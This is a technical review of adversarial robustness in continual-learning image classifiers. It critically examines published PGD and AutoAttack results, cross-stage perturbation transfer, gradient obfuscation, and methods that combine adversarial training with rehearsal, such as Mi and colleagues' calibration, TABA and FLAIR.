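IMEX-Reg had even task probabilities and, in plots for CIFAR-100, the highest accuracy on corrupted images and under PGD. The plots compare only ER, DER++, OCDNet and IMEX-Reg, and they don't adjust for clean accuracy. With 200 stored images, IMEX-Reg classified 48.5% of clean images correctly and DER++ 29.6%, so IMEX-Reg would lead under a mild attack even if both networks lost the same share of their accuracy. The ablation measured only clean accuracy, so it can't show which component helps against corruption or attack. As with TARC, the contrastive head trains on colour-distorted images.

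OCDNet, a 2022 method that combines an EMA copy, contrastive distillation and rotation prediction, is the most informative case. Under PGD, it was much more accurate than DER++. Under corruption, it was no better. The corruption test used 500 stored images, with which OCDNet reached 54.1% on clean images and DER++ 41.4%. If their accuracies on corrupted images were equal, OCDNet kept only about three quarters of the share that DER++ kept. One set of losses thus went with a higher accuracy under attack and a lower relative robustness to corruption, which is hard to reconcile with a single underlying improvement. (The attack test used 200 stored images, so the networks were not the same ones.)

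The attacks were probably weak. The IMEX-Reg paper used ten-step PGD at "intensities" from 0.25 to 2 but doesn't state the unit. If the unit is 1/255, the strongest attack was limited to 2/255, a quarter of the usual 8/255.

The BiRT tests go up to strength 32, also without a unit, and their results look wrong if the unit is 1/255. An undefended network normally loses nearly all its accuracy to PGD at 8/255, yet BiRT and DyTox both kept 54% of theirs at strength 8. Accuracy also dropped nine points between strengths 0 and 1 but hardly changed between 2 and 4, falling from 39.8% to 39.0% for BiRT. Either the unit is smaller than 1/255 or the attack often missed perturbations that would have caused errors. The results can be used to rank networks under mild perturbation, but they aren't evidence that any of the networks is robust in the sense that Mądry and colleagues used.

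### Changing the bias alone

These methods all reduce forgetting, improve the features and average the weights, and they sometimes add new augmentation. When bias falls and robustness rises together, any of these changes could have caused both. A direct test would change only the bias and then measure accuracy on corrupted and perturbed images. None of these studies did that. The experiment with heavier replay came closest, but it failed to reduce the bias and included no robustness test.

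The tools for such an experiment already exist. Deng and colleagues' constant offset changes the balance between the last task and the rest without altering the features. Their altered versions of DER++ could show whether matching the later classes' logits, which mainly affects bias, also improves robustness to corruption. ER-ACE would be a useful third comparison, since it reduces cross-task errors with little effect on errors within tasks.

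Even a positive result might not show that a network has become less sensitive to perturbations, because removing bias can by itself raise accuracy under attack. For example, if an aeroplane image gets a logit of 5.0 for aeroplane and 4.8 for ship, a small perturbation that raises the ship logit by 1.0 changes the prediction to ship. If ship belongs to the last task and an offset has already lowered all that task's logits by 2.0, the perturbed ship logit is only 3.8 and the prediction stays correct. The perturbation moves the logits as far as before, but the aeroplane has a wider margin. Ships lose the same margin, so a perturbation that used to leave them correctly classified may now cause an error. Reporting robust accuracy separately for old and new tasks would reveal this trade-off, which an average over all tasks can hide.

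## How vulnerable are continual learners to adversarial perturbations?

Without adversarial training, continual learners fail almost completely against perturbations at the usual limit of 8/255. Ordinary networks trained on all classes together fail too, so this result alone doesn't show that learning in sequence makes a network more fragile. Sequential learning might still do so, because task-recency bias narrows the margins of images from old classes. Attackers may also have an earlier version of a model that keeps changing, which gives them another way to attack the current one.

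The attacks in this section change only test images, whereas data poisoning and replay attacks such as *Amnesia* (2026) interfere with training.

### Attacks on old and new classes

In *Susceptibility of Continual Learning Against Adversarial Attacks*, Khan, Zaidi and colleagues (2023) attacked seven methods on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Three (EWC, its online version and synaptic intelligence) penalise changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. The others were Learning without Forgetting, two methods that replay images from a generative model, and iCaRL. The results also include an eighth method, XdG, which switches off different units for each task.

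The attacks were FGSM, PGD and Carlini–Wagner, which searches for the smallest change that alters the prediction. Each had an untargeted version, which succeeds if the network makes any wrong prediction, and a targeted version, which succeeds only if the network predicts a class the attacker chose. Khan and colleagues conclude that in the task-, domain- and class-incremental settings, an attacker can make the network misclassify images of any class, old or new, as a chosen class from another task.

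The class-incremental test covered only iCaRL, which classified 90.4% of clean digits correctly. The figures reported for untargeted attacks are 0.5% with FGSM, 3.7% with PGD and 0.1% with Carlini–Wagner. The caption calls these decreases in accuracy, but they make sense only as the accuracy that remained. The targeted Carlini–Wagner figure is 10.0%, which is the accuracy expected if the attack makes iCaRL classify every image as one chosen digit, because a tenth of the images show that digit. Targeted PGD left accuracy at 27.8%, so it failed on some images.

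The task-incremental figures are harder to interpret. For EWC, clean accuracy is 98.5%, and the figure for the untargeted Carlini–Wagner attack is also 98.5%. The second figure could be the drop in accuracy, which would mean the attack reduced accuracy to zero, or the remaining accuracy, which would mean the attack had no effect.

Khan and colleagues also found older tasks easier to attack than recent ones, though their tables give only averages over tasks. They didn't test a jointly trained network or state the perturbation sizes, so their experiments show that these learners are vulnerable, but not that continual learning is the reason.

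### Complete failure at the usual limit

Mi, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Memory-Based Continual Learner*, did include a jointly trained network. They trained ResNet-18s on the five-task CIFAR-10 sequence and attacked them with 20 steps of PGD at 8/255. These are the results without adversarial training:

| Training | Stored images | Clean, class-incremental (%) | Attacked, class-incremental (%) | Attacked, task given (%) |
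|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | all | 91.81 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Sequential only | 0 | 19.66 | 5.17 | 4.44 |
| ER | 200 | 48.80 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| ER | 5,120 | 83.34 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| DER++ | 200 | 65.55 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| DER++ | 5,120 | 85.74 | 1.51 | 0.82 |

Joint training and rehearsal both end with accuracy near zero, so this test can't rank them, and the difference between 0.27% and 0.00% isn't evidence that rehearsal adds robustness. Every sequentially trained network in the table has higher class-incremental accuracy than within-task accuracy, which is impossible on the same images. The perturbations in the two columns must therefore differ, and if the same networks were used in both tests, the class-incremental attack missed some perturbations that would have worked. Differences of a few tenths of a point probably reflect how well the attack searched.

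The 5.17% for plain sequential training is larger, but it varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 2.58 points. This network recognises almost nothing except ships and trucks, so 5.17% overall means it still classified about a quarter of those correctly under attack. The forgetting figures suggest that this also happened earlier in the sequence. Forgetting under attack was 33.31 points, so peak accuracy under attack must have averaged at least 33% across the first four tasks. A network that has just learned two classes may have wide margins between them, or it may be so confident that PGD gets misleading gradients from it. These results don't show which explanation is right.

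Accuracy is much higher under a weaker attack. Kwon and Kim (2023), in *Enhancing Accuracy and Robustness through Adversarial Training in Class Incremental Continual Learning*, used the same limit and step size but only four steps. Four steps of 2/255 are just enough to cover a distance of 8/255, which leaves none for correcting the direction. With 200 stored images, plain rehearsal had an accuracy of 13.15%, DER 15.47% and DER++ 16.48%. Clean accuracies were close to those in the table above, so the number of steps probably explains much of the gap, although the training may also have differed.

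Even this ranking is weak evidence about robustness, because the methods kept nearly the same share of their clean accuracy under attack. Plain rehearsal kept 27%, and DER and DER++ each kept 26%. DER++ did best under attack because it had forgotten less.

### What a graded test could show

A better comparison would start with tiny perturbations and increase their size until each network fails. To see what this would measure, let $m_j(x) = o_y(x) - o_j(x)$ be the margin by which the correct class $y$ beats class $j$. If the network is roughly linear near the image, changing every pixel by at most $\varepsilon$ can lower this margin by up to $\varepsilon\lVert\nabla_x m_j\rVert_1$. The smallest perturbation that causes an error is then about

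$$\varepsilon^*(x) \approx \min_{j\ne y} \frac{m_j(x)}{\lVert\nabla_x m_j(x)\rVert_1}.$$

An image can therefore be easy to attack because its margin is narrow, which recency bias can cause for old classes, or because small changes to its pixels change the logits a lot.

Suppose a model scores the correct class 2 points above ship for an aeroplane image, and 10 points above aeroplane for a ship image. The gradient norm is 500 for both, with pixel values from 0 to 1. A perturbation of about 0.004, or 1/255, is then enough to make the model misclassify the aeroplane image, while the ship image requires 0.02, or about 5/255. An attack at 8/255 would cause both images to be misclassified, but one at 2/255 would affect only the aeroplane image.

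Let $A(\varepsilon)$ be the accuracy under the strongest attack of size $\varepsilon$. Dividing by clean accuracy $A(0)$ removes the direct effect of forgetting, and the area under the resulting curve has a simple meaning:

$$\int_0^\infty \frac{A(\varepsilon)}{A(0)}\,d\varepsilon = \text{the average of } \varepsilon^* \text{ over correctly classified images}.$$

If accuracy fell at similar rates under joint training and rehearsal as perturbations grew, sequential learning would have reduced accuracy but not robustness. If it fell faster with rehearsal, but only on old tasks, that would suggest narrow margins for those tasks. Fitting an offset to the last task's logits would test this, because it widens those margins. If within-task accuracy also fell faster, the features would probably be more sensitive. The comparison should use images that both networks classify correctly, because the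 images a network still classifies correctly after forgetting may be unusually easy.

*Improving Task-free Continual Learning by Distributionally Robust Memory Evolution* (2022) tested rehearsal networks on CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet against 20-step PGD attacks at every perturbation size from 1/255 to 10/255, but didn't include a jointly trained network. Its methods alter stored images during training to make them harder to classify. Two of them were 4 to 12 points more accurate under attack than plain rehearsal, depending on the perturbation size. On CIFAR-100 their accuracy on clean images was only about one point higher, so reduced forgetting can't explain the gain.

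The results for the smallest perturbations in that test need some caution because the step size was always 2/255. When the perturbation limit was 1/255, each step was twice the limit, so the attack could only move pixels between the extremes of their allowed range and not refine the perturbation. Still, the experiment shows that rehearsal networks with similar clean accuracy can differ under mild attacks, which a single test at 8/255 would probably hide.

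### Perturbations computed on an earlier stage

A continual learner has many versions, one for each stage of training. An attacker might get an old version from a retired device or an earlier release without access to the current one. Two studies from 2025 examined whether perturbations computed on the old version still fool the current one.

*Exploring Cross-Stage Adversarial Transferability in Class-Incremental Continual Learning* (Kim and Lee, 2025) tests untargeted attacks by an attacker who has the full weights of the network from an earlier stage and knows which classes each stage added. The paper evaluates iCaRL, ER-ACE, the related ER-AML, and GDumb, which normally retrains a network from scratch on its buffer. The success rate counts only images that the final network classifies correctly without a perturbation, so forgetting doesn't count as a successful attack.

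On CIFAR-100 in ten stages, with a limit of 8/255, the success rates against the final network were as follows:

| Method | PGD, from stage 1 (%) | PGD, direct (%) | AutoAttack, from stage 1 (%) | AutoAttack, direct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iCaRL | 70 | 89 | 65 | 93 |
| GDumb | 71 | 94 | 11 | 97 |
| ER-ACE | 84 | 82 | 44 | 86 |
| ER-AML | 74 | 78 | 27 | 84 |

Nine further stages of training gave little protection against PGD. AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks, was stronger than PGD when applied directly to each of the four methods, but its perturbations transferred less well. It stops at the first perturbation that succeeds, which may only just cross the old network's decision boundary. The standard program also leaves an image unchanged if the network used to generate the attack already misclassifies it.

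Kim and Lee attribute the transfer partly to the similarity between stages. On MNIST, perturbations from later stages, whose weights and features were more like the final network's, generally worked better. But the test images changed too, because each stage was scored on all the classes learned by then, from ten old classes at stage 1 to all 100 at stage 10. This may be why perturbations from ER-ACE's first stage appear to beat the direct attack.

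The GDumb result also casts doubt on continual updating as the main cause of transfer. If GDumb trained each network from scratch, the final network did not develop from the earlier ones, although they shared training images and perhaps starting weights. PGD perturbations still transferred in 71% of cases. Adversarial perturbations also often transfer between separately trained networks, and the study has no control using such networks to show how much continual learning adds.

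Their other explanation is that robustness declines as the network learns more classes. Perturbations from stage 4 worked better on stage 5 than the reverse, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels grew from stage to stage. However, that gradient is

$$\nabla_x \ell = \sum_k \big(p_k - \mathbb{1}[k=y]\big)\nabla_x o_k,$$

so it can grow simply because the network has become less certain of the correct class. The logits need not have become more sensitive to the pixels.

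Targeted perturbations are less durable. In *Improving Sustainability of Adversarial Examples in Class-Incremental Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) considered an attacker who has the first-stage network, the names of all present and future classes, public images and a public pretrained model. The attacker can't see the learner's training data or how later updates work, and must find one fixed perturbation that makes the network assign any image to a chosen class.

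One study tested nine learning methods, including plain fine-tuning, rehearsal, BiC, iCaRL and PodNet, on CIFAR-100 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet, each split into ten stages of ten classes. Averaged over the stages after the first, six existing attacks succeeded in about 7% of cases, while a new attack designed to survive model updates succeeded in 35%. Success depended strongly on the learner. Over all ten stages on CIFAR-100, the new attack's average success rate was 9% against plain fine-tuning and 85% against PodNet, which uses distillation to keep features stable. Preventing forgetting may therefore also preserve the directions that an old perturbation exploits.

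The two studies are compatible. An old perturbation may still cause an image to be misclassified after the boundaries have moved, even if it no longer pushes the image into a particular wrong class. The studies' success rates aren't directly comparable, because Liu and colleagues allowed changes of 32/255, four times the usual limit. With skyscrapers as the target, halving that limit reduced the new attack's average success from 77% to 54%.

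### When the gradient misleads the attack

A network can appear robust because the attack failed to find a perturbation that would fool it. This problem is called gradient obfuscation when the network's gradients are missing, unstable or misleading. Operations without a useful derivative and randomness at test time can cause it.

Extreme confidence is another cause. If every other logit is more than about 100 below the correct one, the other classes' probabilities round to zero in 32-bit arithmetic and the correct class's probability rounds to one. The gradient formula above then gives zero, so PGD never changes the input, even though a perturbation that changes the logits by more than 100 may exist. Less extreme confidence can also make gradient attacks unreliable, and rehearsal networks are often badly overconfident.

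The simplest way to check a robustness result is to run a stronger attack, with more steps, several random starting points and larger perturbation limits. Accuracy should eventually reach zero as the limit grows, and PGD should do at least as well as FGSM at the same limit. In the iCaRL test of Khan and colleagues, accuracy was 0.5% under FGSM but 3.7% under PGD, so their PGD was either badly tuned or had a smaller limit. The nearly flat stretch in BiRT's results between strengths 2 and 4 is a similar warning sign.

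Gradient-free attacks use only the network's outputs. The Square attack, for example, changes random square patches and keeps the changes that bring the image closer to being misclassified. AutoAttack combines it with two versions of PGD and a search for small perturbations that cross the decision boundary. One PGD version compares logits in a way that doesn't depend on their scale, which helps it attack overconfident networks. Mi and colleagues report AutoAttack results for adversarially trained networks, but the same test on their sequentially trained network could show whether its 5.17% was real.

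On MNIST, Kim and Lee allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.3, yet direct PGD attacks on GDumb, ER-ACE and ER-AML succeeded in only 13% to 15% of cases. Undefended digit classifiers normally fail almost completely at that limit. Obfuscated gradients are an unlikely explanation, because AutoAttack, which includes the gradient-free Square attack, succeeded in only 15% to 19% of cases. The limit may instead have applied to rescaled pixel values, which would make the real changes smaller.

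A third check is to compute perturbations on a similar network and transfer them to the one being tested. If they work better than a direct attack on the same images, the direct attack has failed to find effective perturbations that exist. On CIFAR-100, FGSM perturbations from GDumb's ninth stage fooled the final network in 97.2% of cases, compared with 80.2% for direct FGSM. The ninth stage covers only 90 of the 100 classes, but if all classes contribute equally, the direct rate on those 90 can't exceed $80.2/0.9 \approx 89.1\%$, so different test images can't explain the whole gap. Direct PGD reached 94.4%, so the single step of FGSM was probably too crude for this network.

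Mi and colleagues also use the term "gradient obfuscation" for a training problem, in which a small buffer biases the gradients of an adversarially trained learner. That bias may make the learner less robust, whereas obfuscation in the usual sense makes a network look more robust than it is.

### Weight updates that resemble an attack

*On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes training on a new task as an attack on what the network learned before. In its experiments, the attack is the change that ordinary gradient descent makes to the weights, not a perturbation of the images.

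If the network has reached a minimum of the old task's loss $\mathcal{L}_1$, a small weight update $\Delta\theta$ raises that loss by approximately

$$\tfrac12\,\Delta\theta^\top H_1\,\Delta\theta,$$

where the matrix $H_1$ describes how steeply the loss curves in each direction. Most directions are nearly flat, so a random update does little harm. Peng and colleagues found that nearly 10% of the new-task update, measured by squared length, lay in the 0.06% of directions with the highest curvature.

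As a simplified example, suppose the curvature is 10 in the sensitive directions and zero in all others. A random update of length 1, with 0.0006 of its squared length in the sensitive directions, would raise the old loss by $\tfrac12\times10\times0.0006 = 0.003$. An update of the same length with a tenth of its squared length in those directions would raise it by $\tfrac12\times10\times0.1 = 0.5$, about 167 times as much. The amplification was larger in the real networks, roughly a thousandfold, because the curvature also varies among the sensitive directions.

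This alignment also appeared when the old task was classifying images and the new one was judging the sentiment of sentences, so similar data can't fully explain it. The proposed cause is that training on the old task leaves the weight matrices with only a few strong directions. The old loss's curvature and the new task's gradient both depend on products of these matrices, so they concentrate in the same small part of weight space.

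The proof covers the first update of a deep linear network, which has no activation functions. With $L$ layers of size $d\times d$, the lower bound on the amplification is approximately

$$\frac{L\,d}{2\,\operatorname{erank}\big(\Sigma^{2(1-1/L)}\big)}.$$

$\Sigma$ contains the strengths of the old task's input–output correlations, and the effective rank, $\operatorname{erank}$, is roughly the number that matter. With one layer, the exponent is zero, the effective rank is $d$, and the bound is only $\tfrac12$. With two layers, 784 inputs and an effective rank of 10, the bound is about 78. The theory predicts a sudden change when the network gains a second layer, and one appeared in the experiments.

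The main measurements used no rehearsal, so they don't show how strongly a buffer reduces the alignment. They also don't measure vulnerability to adversarial images, which depends on how the logits respond to changes in the pixels. Forgetting depends on how the loss responds to changes in the weights, and a network could be more sensitive to one kind of change than the other.

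## Can adversarial training be combined with rehearsal?

Rehearsal networks trained on ordinary images fail almost completely against adversarial perturbations at the usual size limit, so the obvious next step is adversarial training on both current and stored images.

The combination gives some protection, but far less than adversarial training on all classes together, and it makes forgetting worse.

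### What the direct combination costs

Mi and colleagues also ran their five-task CIFAR-10 test with adversarially trained ResNet-18s, under the same 20-step PGD attack at 8/255. They first reported the results in 2023 and published the final paper in 2025. The arrows go from clean accuracy with ordinary training to clean accuracy with adversarial training, and the attacked columns give results for adversarial training.

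| Method | Stored images | Clean, class-incremental (%) | Attacked, class-incremental (%) | Clean, task given (%) | Attacked, task given (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | all | 91.8 → 79.3 | 50.9 | 98.2 → 94.8 | 74.6 |
| Sequential only | 0 | 19.7 → 19.3 | 15.7 | 66.8 → 65.3 | 27.7 |
| ER | 200 | 48.8 → 28.2 | 17.9 | 92.9 → 84.5 | 44.3 |
| ER | 5,120 | 83.3 → 61.9 | 27.3 | 96.8 → 91.2 | 56.6 |
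| DER++ | 200 | 65.6 → 45.4 | 14.5 | 92.1 → 83.3 | 36.8 |
| DER++ | 5,120 | 85.7 → 68.7 | 27.0 | 96.1 → 92.0 | 54.3 |

With 200 stored images, adding adversarial training to plain rehearsal raised class-incremental accuracy under attack from 0.3% to 17.9%. But accuracy on clean images fell by 20.6 points, and forgetting of them rose from 60.0 to 80.6 points.

The 17.9% is only about two points higher than the 15.7% that adversarial training reached with no buffer. A network would score 15.7% if it classified 78% of attacked ships and trucks correctly and got every other image wrong. DER++ with a buffer of 200 images did slightly worse under attack than training with no buffer, although its clean accuracy was more than twice as high. Even when plain rehearsal was given the task number and had only two classes to choose from, it classified only 44.3% of attacked images correctly, which is below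 the 50% expected from a coin toss that an attacker can't influence.

For plain rehearsal with 200 images, clean accuracy $J = C - X$ fell by 20.6 points. Within-task accuracy $C$ fell by 8.4 points, and cross-task errors $X$ rose from 44.1 to 56.3 points, so added cross-task errors account for about 12 of the points lost.

Some of the 12 points of added cross-task errors under rehearsal would probably have occurred without recency bias. Joint training has no recent tasks, but its cross-task errors also rose, from 6.4 to 15.5 points. Adversarial training evidently makes classes harder to tell apart in general.

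### Why perturbed images push old classes down harder

For a current image, the gradient on the logit of an old class $k$ is simply $p_k$, the probability that the network gives that class. Gradient descent therefore lowers an old class's logit more when the network finds the class more plausible. If $\tilde x$ is the perturbed version of a current image $x$, Mi and colleagues argue that

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial o_k}(\tilde x) = p_k(\tilde x) \;>\; p_k(x) = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial o_k}(x),$$

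because the perturbation moves probability from the correct class to the others.

Suppose the network assigns a clean photograph of a ship probabilities of 0.8 for ship, 0.1 for truck and 0.1 for the eight old classes together. After the attack, these become 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. The gradient on the ship logit changes from −0.2 to −0.6, and the total gradient on the old logits rises from 0.1 to 0.4. The training step therefore pushes the old logits down four times as hard, which strengthens the same gradient that causes recency bias in ordinary rehearsal.

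The inequality tends to hold but isn't guaranteed. A successful attack lowers the probability of the correct class, but the lost probability could all go to truck, which belongs to the current task. Mi and colleagues expect the lost probability to go to old classes mainly early in a task, when the network still confuses new images with old classes. This fits their finding that, with 200 stored images, the gradient on the logits was larger for perturbed images than for clean ones throughout training. But they measured the gradient's overall size, which doesn't show how much of it fell on old classes.

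The derivation also leaves out the stored images. Perturbing a stored aeroplane lowers the probability that the model assigns to the aeroplane class, so the update raises the aeroplane logit more than it would for the clean image. If perturbation strengthened the gradients from current and stored images equally, the balance between them wouldn't change. In their 2023 preprint, Mi and colleagues report that perturbing only the stored images reduces forgetting of clean images, while perturbing all images increases it. ADRM, which perturbs only the stored images, also improved clean accuracy when it used a small share of perturbed images. The harm therefore seems to come from perturbing the current images, which are far more varied than the few images that the buffer repeats.

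There may be another reason, which Mi and colleagues don't discuss. The offset from class frequencies changes only fairly ambiguous predictions, and an adversarially trained network usually makes more of these. Suppose ships are six times as common in the batches as aeroplanes, and a photograph fits aeroplanes a hundred times better than ships. If adversarial training reduces that factor to four, the offset changes the prediction from aeroplane to ship.

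### Biased gradients from a small buffer

Forgetting doesn't explain the whole gap to joint training. Mi and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity between the gradients of an adversarially trained rehearsal network and those of a jointly trained one. The gradients agreed poorly when 200 images were stored and better when 5,120 were.

They call this training problem gradient obfuscation. In their account, the network overfits to its few old images, so the perturbations it computes for those images during training point in the wrong direction. Training on these perturbations then does little to help the network resist effective ones.

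That is plausible, but the cosine is weak evidence for it. Any two networks that differ this much in accuracy will probably have different gradients, and a larger buffer makes the rehearsal network more like the joint one in every respect. A more direct test would be to replace the perturbations of stored images with ones computed on the joint network and check whether robustness improves.

### Logit calibration and a stricter buffer

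Mi and colleagues propose a separate remedy for each problem. Against the stronger push on old classes, they shift the logits inside the training loss:

$$\tilde o_i = o_i - v_i, \qquad v_i = -\ln\frac{n_i}{\sum_j n_j} - \alpha_i,$$

where $n_i$ is the number of training images of class $i$. Without $\alpha_i$, this is the training version of logit adjustment. The constant $\alpha$, set to 3.5, strengthens the correction. It can only matter if it differs between classes, because softmax ignores a shift that all logits share.

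Suppose only the current classes get the constant, and ships are four times as common as aeroplanes. Inside the loss, this lowers the old logits by $\ln 4 + 3.5 \approx 4.9$ relative to the current ones. For the perturbed ship above, the total probability of the old classes drops from 0.4 to about 0.005, so the update barely lowers their logits. If the network gives the current classes a total probability of 0.1 for a stored aeroplane, the same shift raises it to about 0.94 inside the loss, so the update lowers the ship and truck logits much more.

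ER-ACE goes further by leaving old classes out of the loss on current images. The softer version still compares a new ship with old aeroplanes, and the results below for adversarially trained ER-ACE suggest that this comparison matters for robustness.

The network has outputs for all ten classes from the start, so the calibration also needs a value for classes that haven't arrived yet. Mi and colleagues give them the average $v$ of the classes seen so far, which they call a future prior.

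To counter the biased gradients, the method restricts which images can enter the buffer. It runs ten PGD steps on each image and counts how many produce a misclassification. Only images with a count below five may enter the buffer. This excludes images close to a decision boundary and adds almost no computation, because training computes these perturbations anyway.

They tested the parts on CIFAR-10 with 200 stored images. Here the base was TRADES, a form of adversarial training that adds a penalty for changing the output to the ordinary loss on clean images:

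$$\ell\big(y, f_\theta(x)\big) + 6\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\Vert\, f_\theta(\tilde x)\big).$$

| Training | Clean (%) | Clean forgetting (points) | Attacked (%) | Attacked, task given (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ER + TRADES | 22.4 | 77.3 | 15.7 | 51.3 |
| + calibration | 37.9 | 21.8 | 18.6 | 53.6 |
| + calibration and storage rule | 37.5 | 10.3 | 19.8 | 55.7 |
| + future prior (full method) | 43.3 | 33.4 | 19.9 | 59.4 |

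The calibration raised clean accuracy by 15.5 points but accuracy under attack by only 2.9. In the supplement by Mi and colleagues, the storage rule alone did not improve class-incremental robustness (15.5% accuracy under attack), but it raised accuracy under attack to 59.5% when the task number was given. That matches the full method, so the storage rule could account for all of the task-incremental gain.

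TRADES is a shaky starting point for this comparison. Clean accuracy for ER with TRADES had a standard deviation of 7.1 points across runs, and it was slightly lower with 5,120 stored images (20.4%) than with 200. Starting from standard adversarial training, the full method gained less:

| CIFAR-10, adversarial training with ER | Clean (%) | PGD (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 stored images | 28.2 → 35.7 | 17.9 → 18.4 | 16.9 → 18.2 |
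| 5,120 stored images | 61.9 → 64.3 | 27.3 → 31.3 | 26.7 → 30.5 |

Adding the method to X-DER produced the same pattern, raising clean accuracy by 9.2 points and accuracy under attack by 0.4. On ten-task CIFAR-100 with 500 stored images, clean accuracy rose from 11.9% to 24.1%, while accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 5.5% to 6.7%. Correcting the bias thus recovers much of the clean accuracy but little of the robustness. The exception is a vision transformer, for which the method raised clean accuracy from 29.2% to 40.4% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 17.7% to 30.2% on CIFAR-10 with 200 stored images.

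Mi and colleagues also ran stronger tests. Robustness held up when the attack used the same calibrated logits as training, though they note that the calibration weakened the attack. They also tried RayS, an attack that sees only the predicted class and gets 10,000 queries per image. With 200 stored images, the "defence success rate" under RayS was 7.6% for ER with TRADES and 17.5% for the full method. The supplement doesn't define this rate. If it means accuracy, the baseline fell from 15.5% under AutoAttack to 7.6% under RayS, so about half of its apparent robustness wasn't real. In that case, the full method lost only about a point, and its advantage may be larger than the AutoAttack figures suggest.

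The task-incremental AutoAttack results need more caution. On CIFAR-100 with 500 stored images, ER with standard adversarial training kept 19.6% accuracy under AutoAttack and 17.4% under PGD, although AutoAttack should be the stronger attack. One possible explanation is that AutoAttack stopped once an image was classified into another task's class, which doesn't count as an error when the task number is given.

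### Mixing images across the boundary

Excluding images near a decision boundary conflicts with earlier work by Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023). In *Towards Adversarially Robust Continual Learning*, they argue that these images contribute most to robustness, so a learner should train on more of them. They start from iCaRL, apply its classification and distillation losses to perturbed images, and add a step called Task-Aware Boundary Augmentation (TABA).

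TABA collects the images whose perturbed versions the network misclassified in the previous pass. It keeps those from old tasks ($x_o$) apart from those of the new task ($x_n$), and blends one of each:

$$\bar x = \lambda x_o + (1-\lambda)x_n, \qquad \bar y = \lambda y_o + (1-\lambda)y_n, \qquad \lambda\in[0.45,\,0.55].$$

For example, the method blends an image of an aeroplane with one of a ship, both easy to attack, in equal parts and splits the label equally between the two classes. It then perturbs the blend and trains on it with the same two losses. Every blend contains an old image, so the method also gives old classes more weight.

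With 2,000 stored images on five-task CIFAR-10, Bai and colleagues report these class-incremental results at 8/255:

| Training | Clean (%) | PGD (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| iCaRL, ordinary | 67.2 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| iCaRL, adversarial | 60.4 | 36.8 | 16.7 |
| + boundary images in the buffer | 66.5 | 36.9 | 10.9 |
| + ordinary MixUp | 47.0 | 33.1 | 20.4 |
| + TABA | 66.0 | 38.4 | 19.7 |

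In these results, TABA recovers nearly all the clean accuracy and adds three points of accuracy under AutoAttack. Ordinary MixUp, which blends any two images in any proportion, is slightly more robust, but its clean accuracy is 19 points lower than TABA's. Simply storing boundary images makes the network less robust, which supports the storage rule of Mi and colleagues.

However, TABA's accuracy falls suspiciously far, from 38.4% under PGD to 19.7% under AutoAttack at the same perturbation limit. In tests by Mi and colleagues, adversarially trained ER lost only about one point between the two attacks. Bai and colleagues attacked with the same PGD settings they used in training, and seven steps seem to have missed many perturbations that would have worked, so only the AutoAttack results deserve much weight.

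*Enhancing Robustness in Incremental Learning with Adversarial Training* (Cho, Lee and Kim, 2025) later re-tested TABA and found no benefit, using its own implementation because no code was available. With $\lambda = 0.5$, TABA reached 40.5% accuracy on clean images and 18.5% under AutoAttack. It did best with $\lambda = 0$, which leaves old images out of the blend entirely, reaching 59.9% and 24.2%. Adversarially trained iCaRL without augmentation reached 57.8% and 25.9%. The two groups' results for adversarially trained iCaRL differ by nine points under AutoAttack, so the training details matter more here than TABA itself.

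### Separate losses and a preserved response to perturbation

Cho and colleagues noticed the same conflict as Mi and colleagues. The attack on a new image often raises the output for an old class, learning the new image then requires lowering that output, and distillation tries to keep it where it was. Their method, FLAIR, avoids the conflict by leaving the old outputs out of the loss for new labels. Its loss has three terms:

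$$\mathrm{BCE}\big(f_t^{\text{new}}(\tilde x),\, y\big) + \alpha\,\mathrm{BCE}\big(f_t^{\text{old}}(\tilde x),\, f_{t-1}(\tilde x)\big) + \beta\, D\big(\Delta f_t,\, \Delta f_{t-1}\big).$$

Binary cross-entropy (BCE) treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. In the $\alpha$ term, the network as it was before the current task, $f_{t-1}$, supplies targets for the old classes on the perturbed image. The published settings are $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 2$.

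The $\beta$ term is new. It compares how much the perturbation $\delta$ changes the outputs of the two networks:

$$\Delta f_t = f_t(x+\delta) - f_t(x) \approx \nabla f_t(x)^\top\delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H_t(x)\,\delta.$$

Suppose both networks give a clean image an output of 0.9 for cat, and the perturbation lowers this to 0.8 in the old network and 0.5 in the current one. The loss penalises the difference between these changes, −0.1 and −0.4, even though the clean outputs agree. By the approximation above, matching the changes also roughly preserves the gradient and curvature with respect to the pixels. Adversarial training makes a network's loss flat around each image, and Cho and colleagues found that learning new tasks destroys this flatness.

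FLAIR+ adds random image operations from RandAugment or AutoAugment, because adversarial training needs more varied data than ordinary training. Cho and colleagues also applied adversarial training to the common continual-learning methods, with and without the same augmentation. With 2,000 stored images on CIFAR-10, the results were:

| Method | Clean (%) | AutoAttack (%) | Clean, augmented (%) | AutoAttack, augmented (%) |
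|---|---|---|---|---|
| ER | 52.0 | 23.9 | 52.4 | 22.5 |
| ER-ACE | 62.9 | 19.6 | 62.4 | 19.9 |
| iCaRL | 57.8 | 25.9 | 55.4 | 26.6 |
| LUCIR | 62.9 | 26.1 | 61.5 | 29.8 |
| FLAIR | 63.8 | 27.7 | 61.3 | 30.1 |

FLAIR is the most robust in both comparisons, but its lead over LUCIR is small, especially with augmentation (0.3 points). On CIFAR-100, FLAIR leads adversarially trained iCaRL under AutoAttack by 5.3 points without augmentation (13.5% against 8.2%) but by only 0.8 points with it. Much of what FLAIR+ achieves on these two datasets therefore comes from augmentation. On house-number photographs (SVHN), FLAIR+ keeps a clear lead under AutoAttack, with 40.1% against 33.2% for the best other augmented method.

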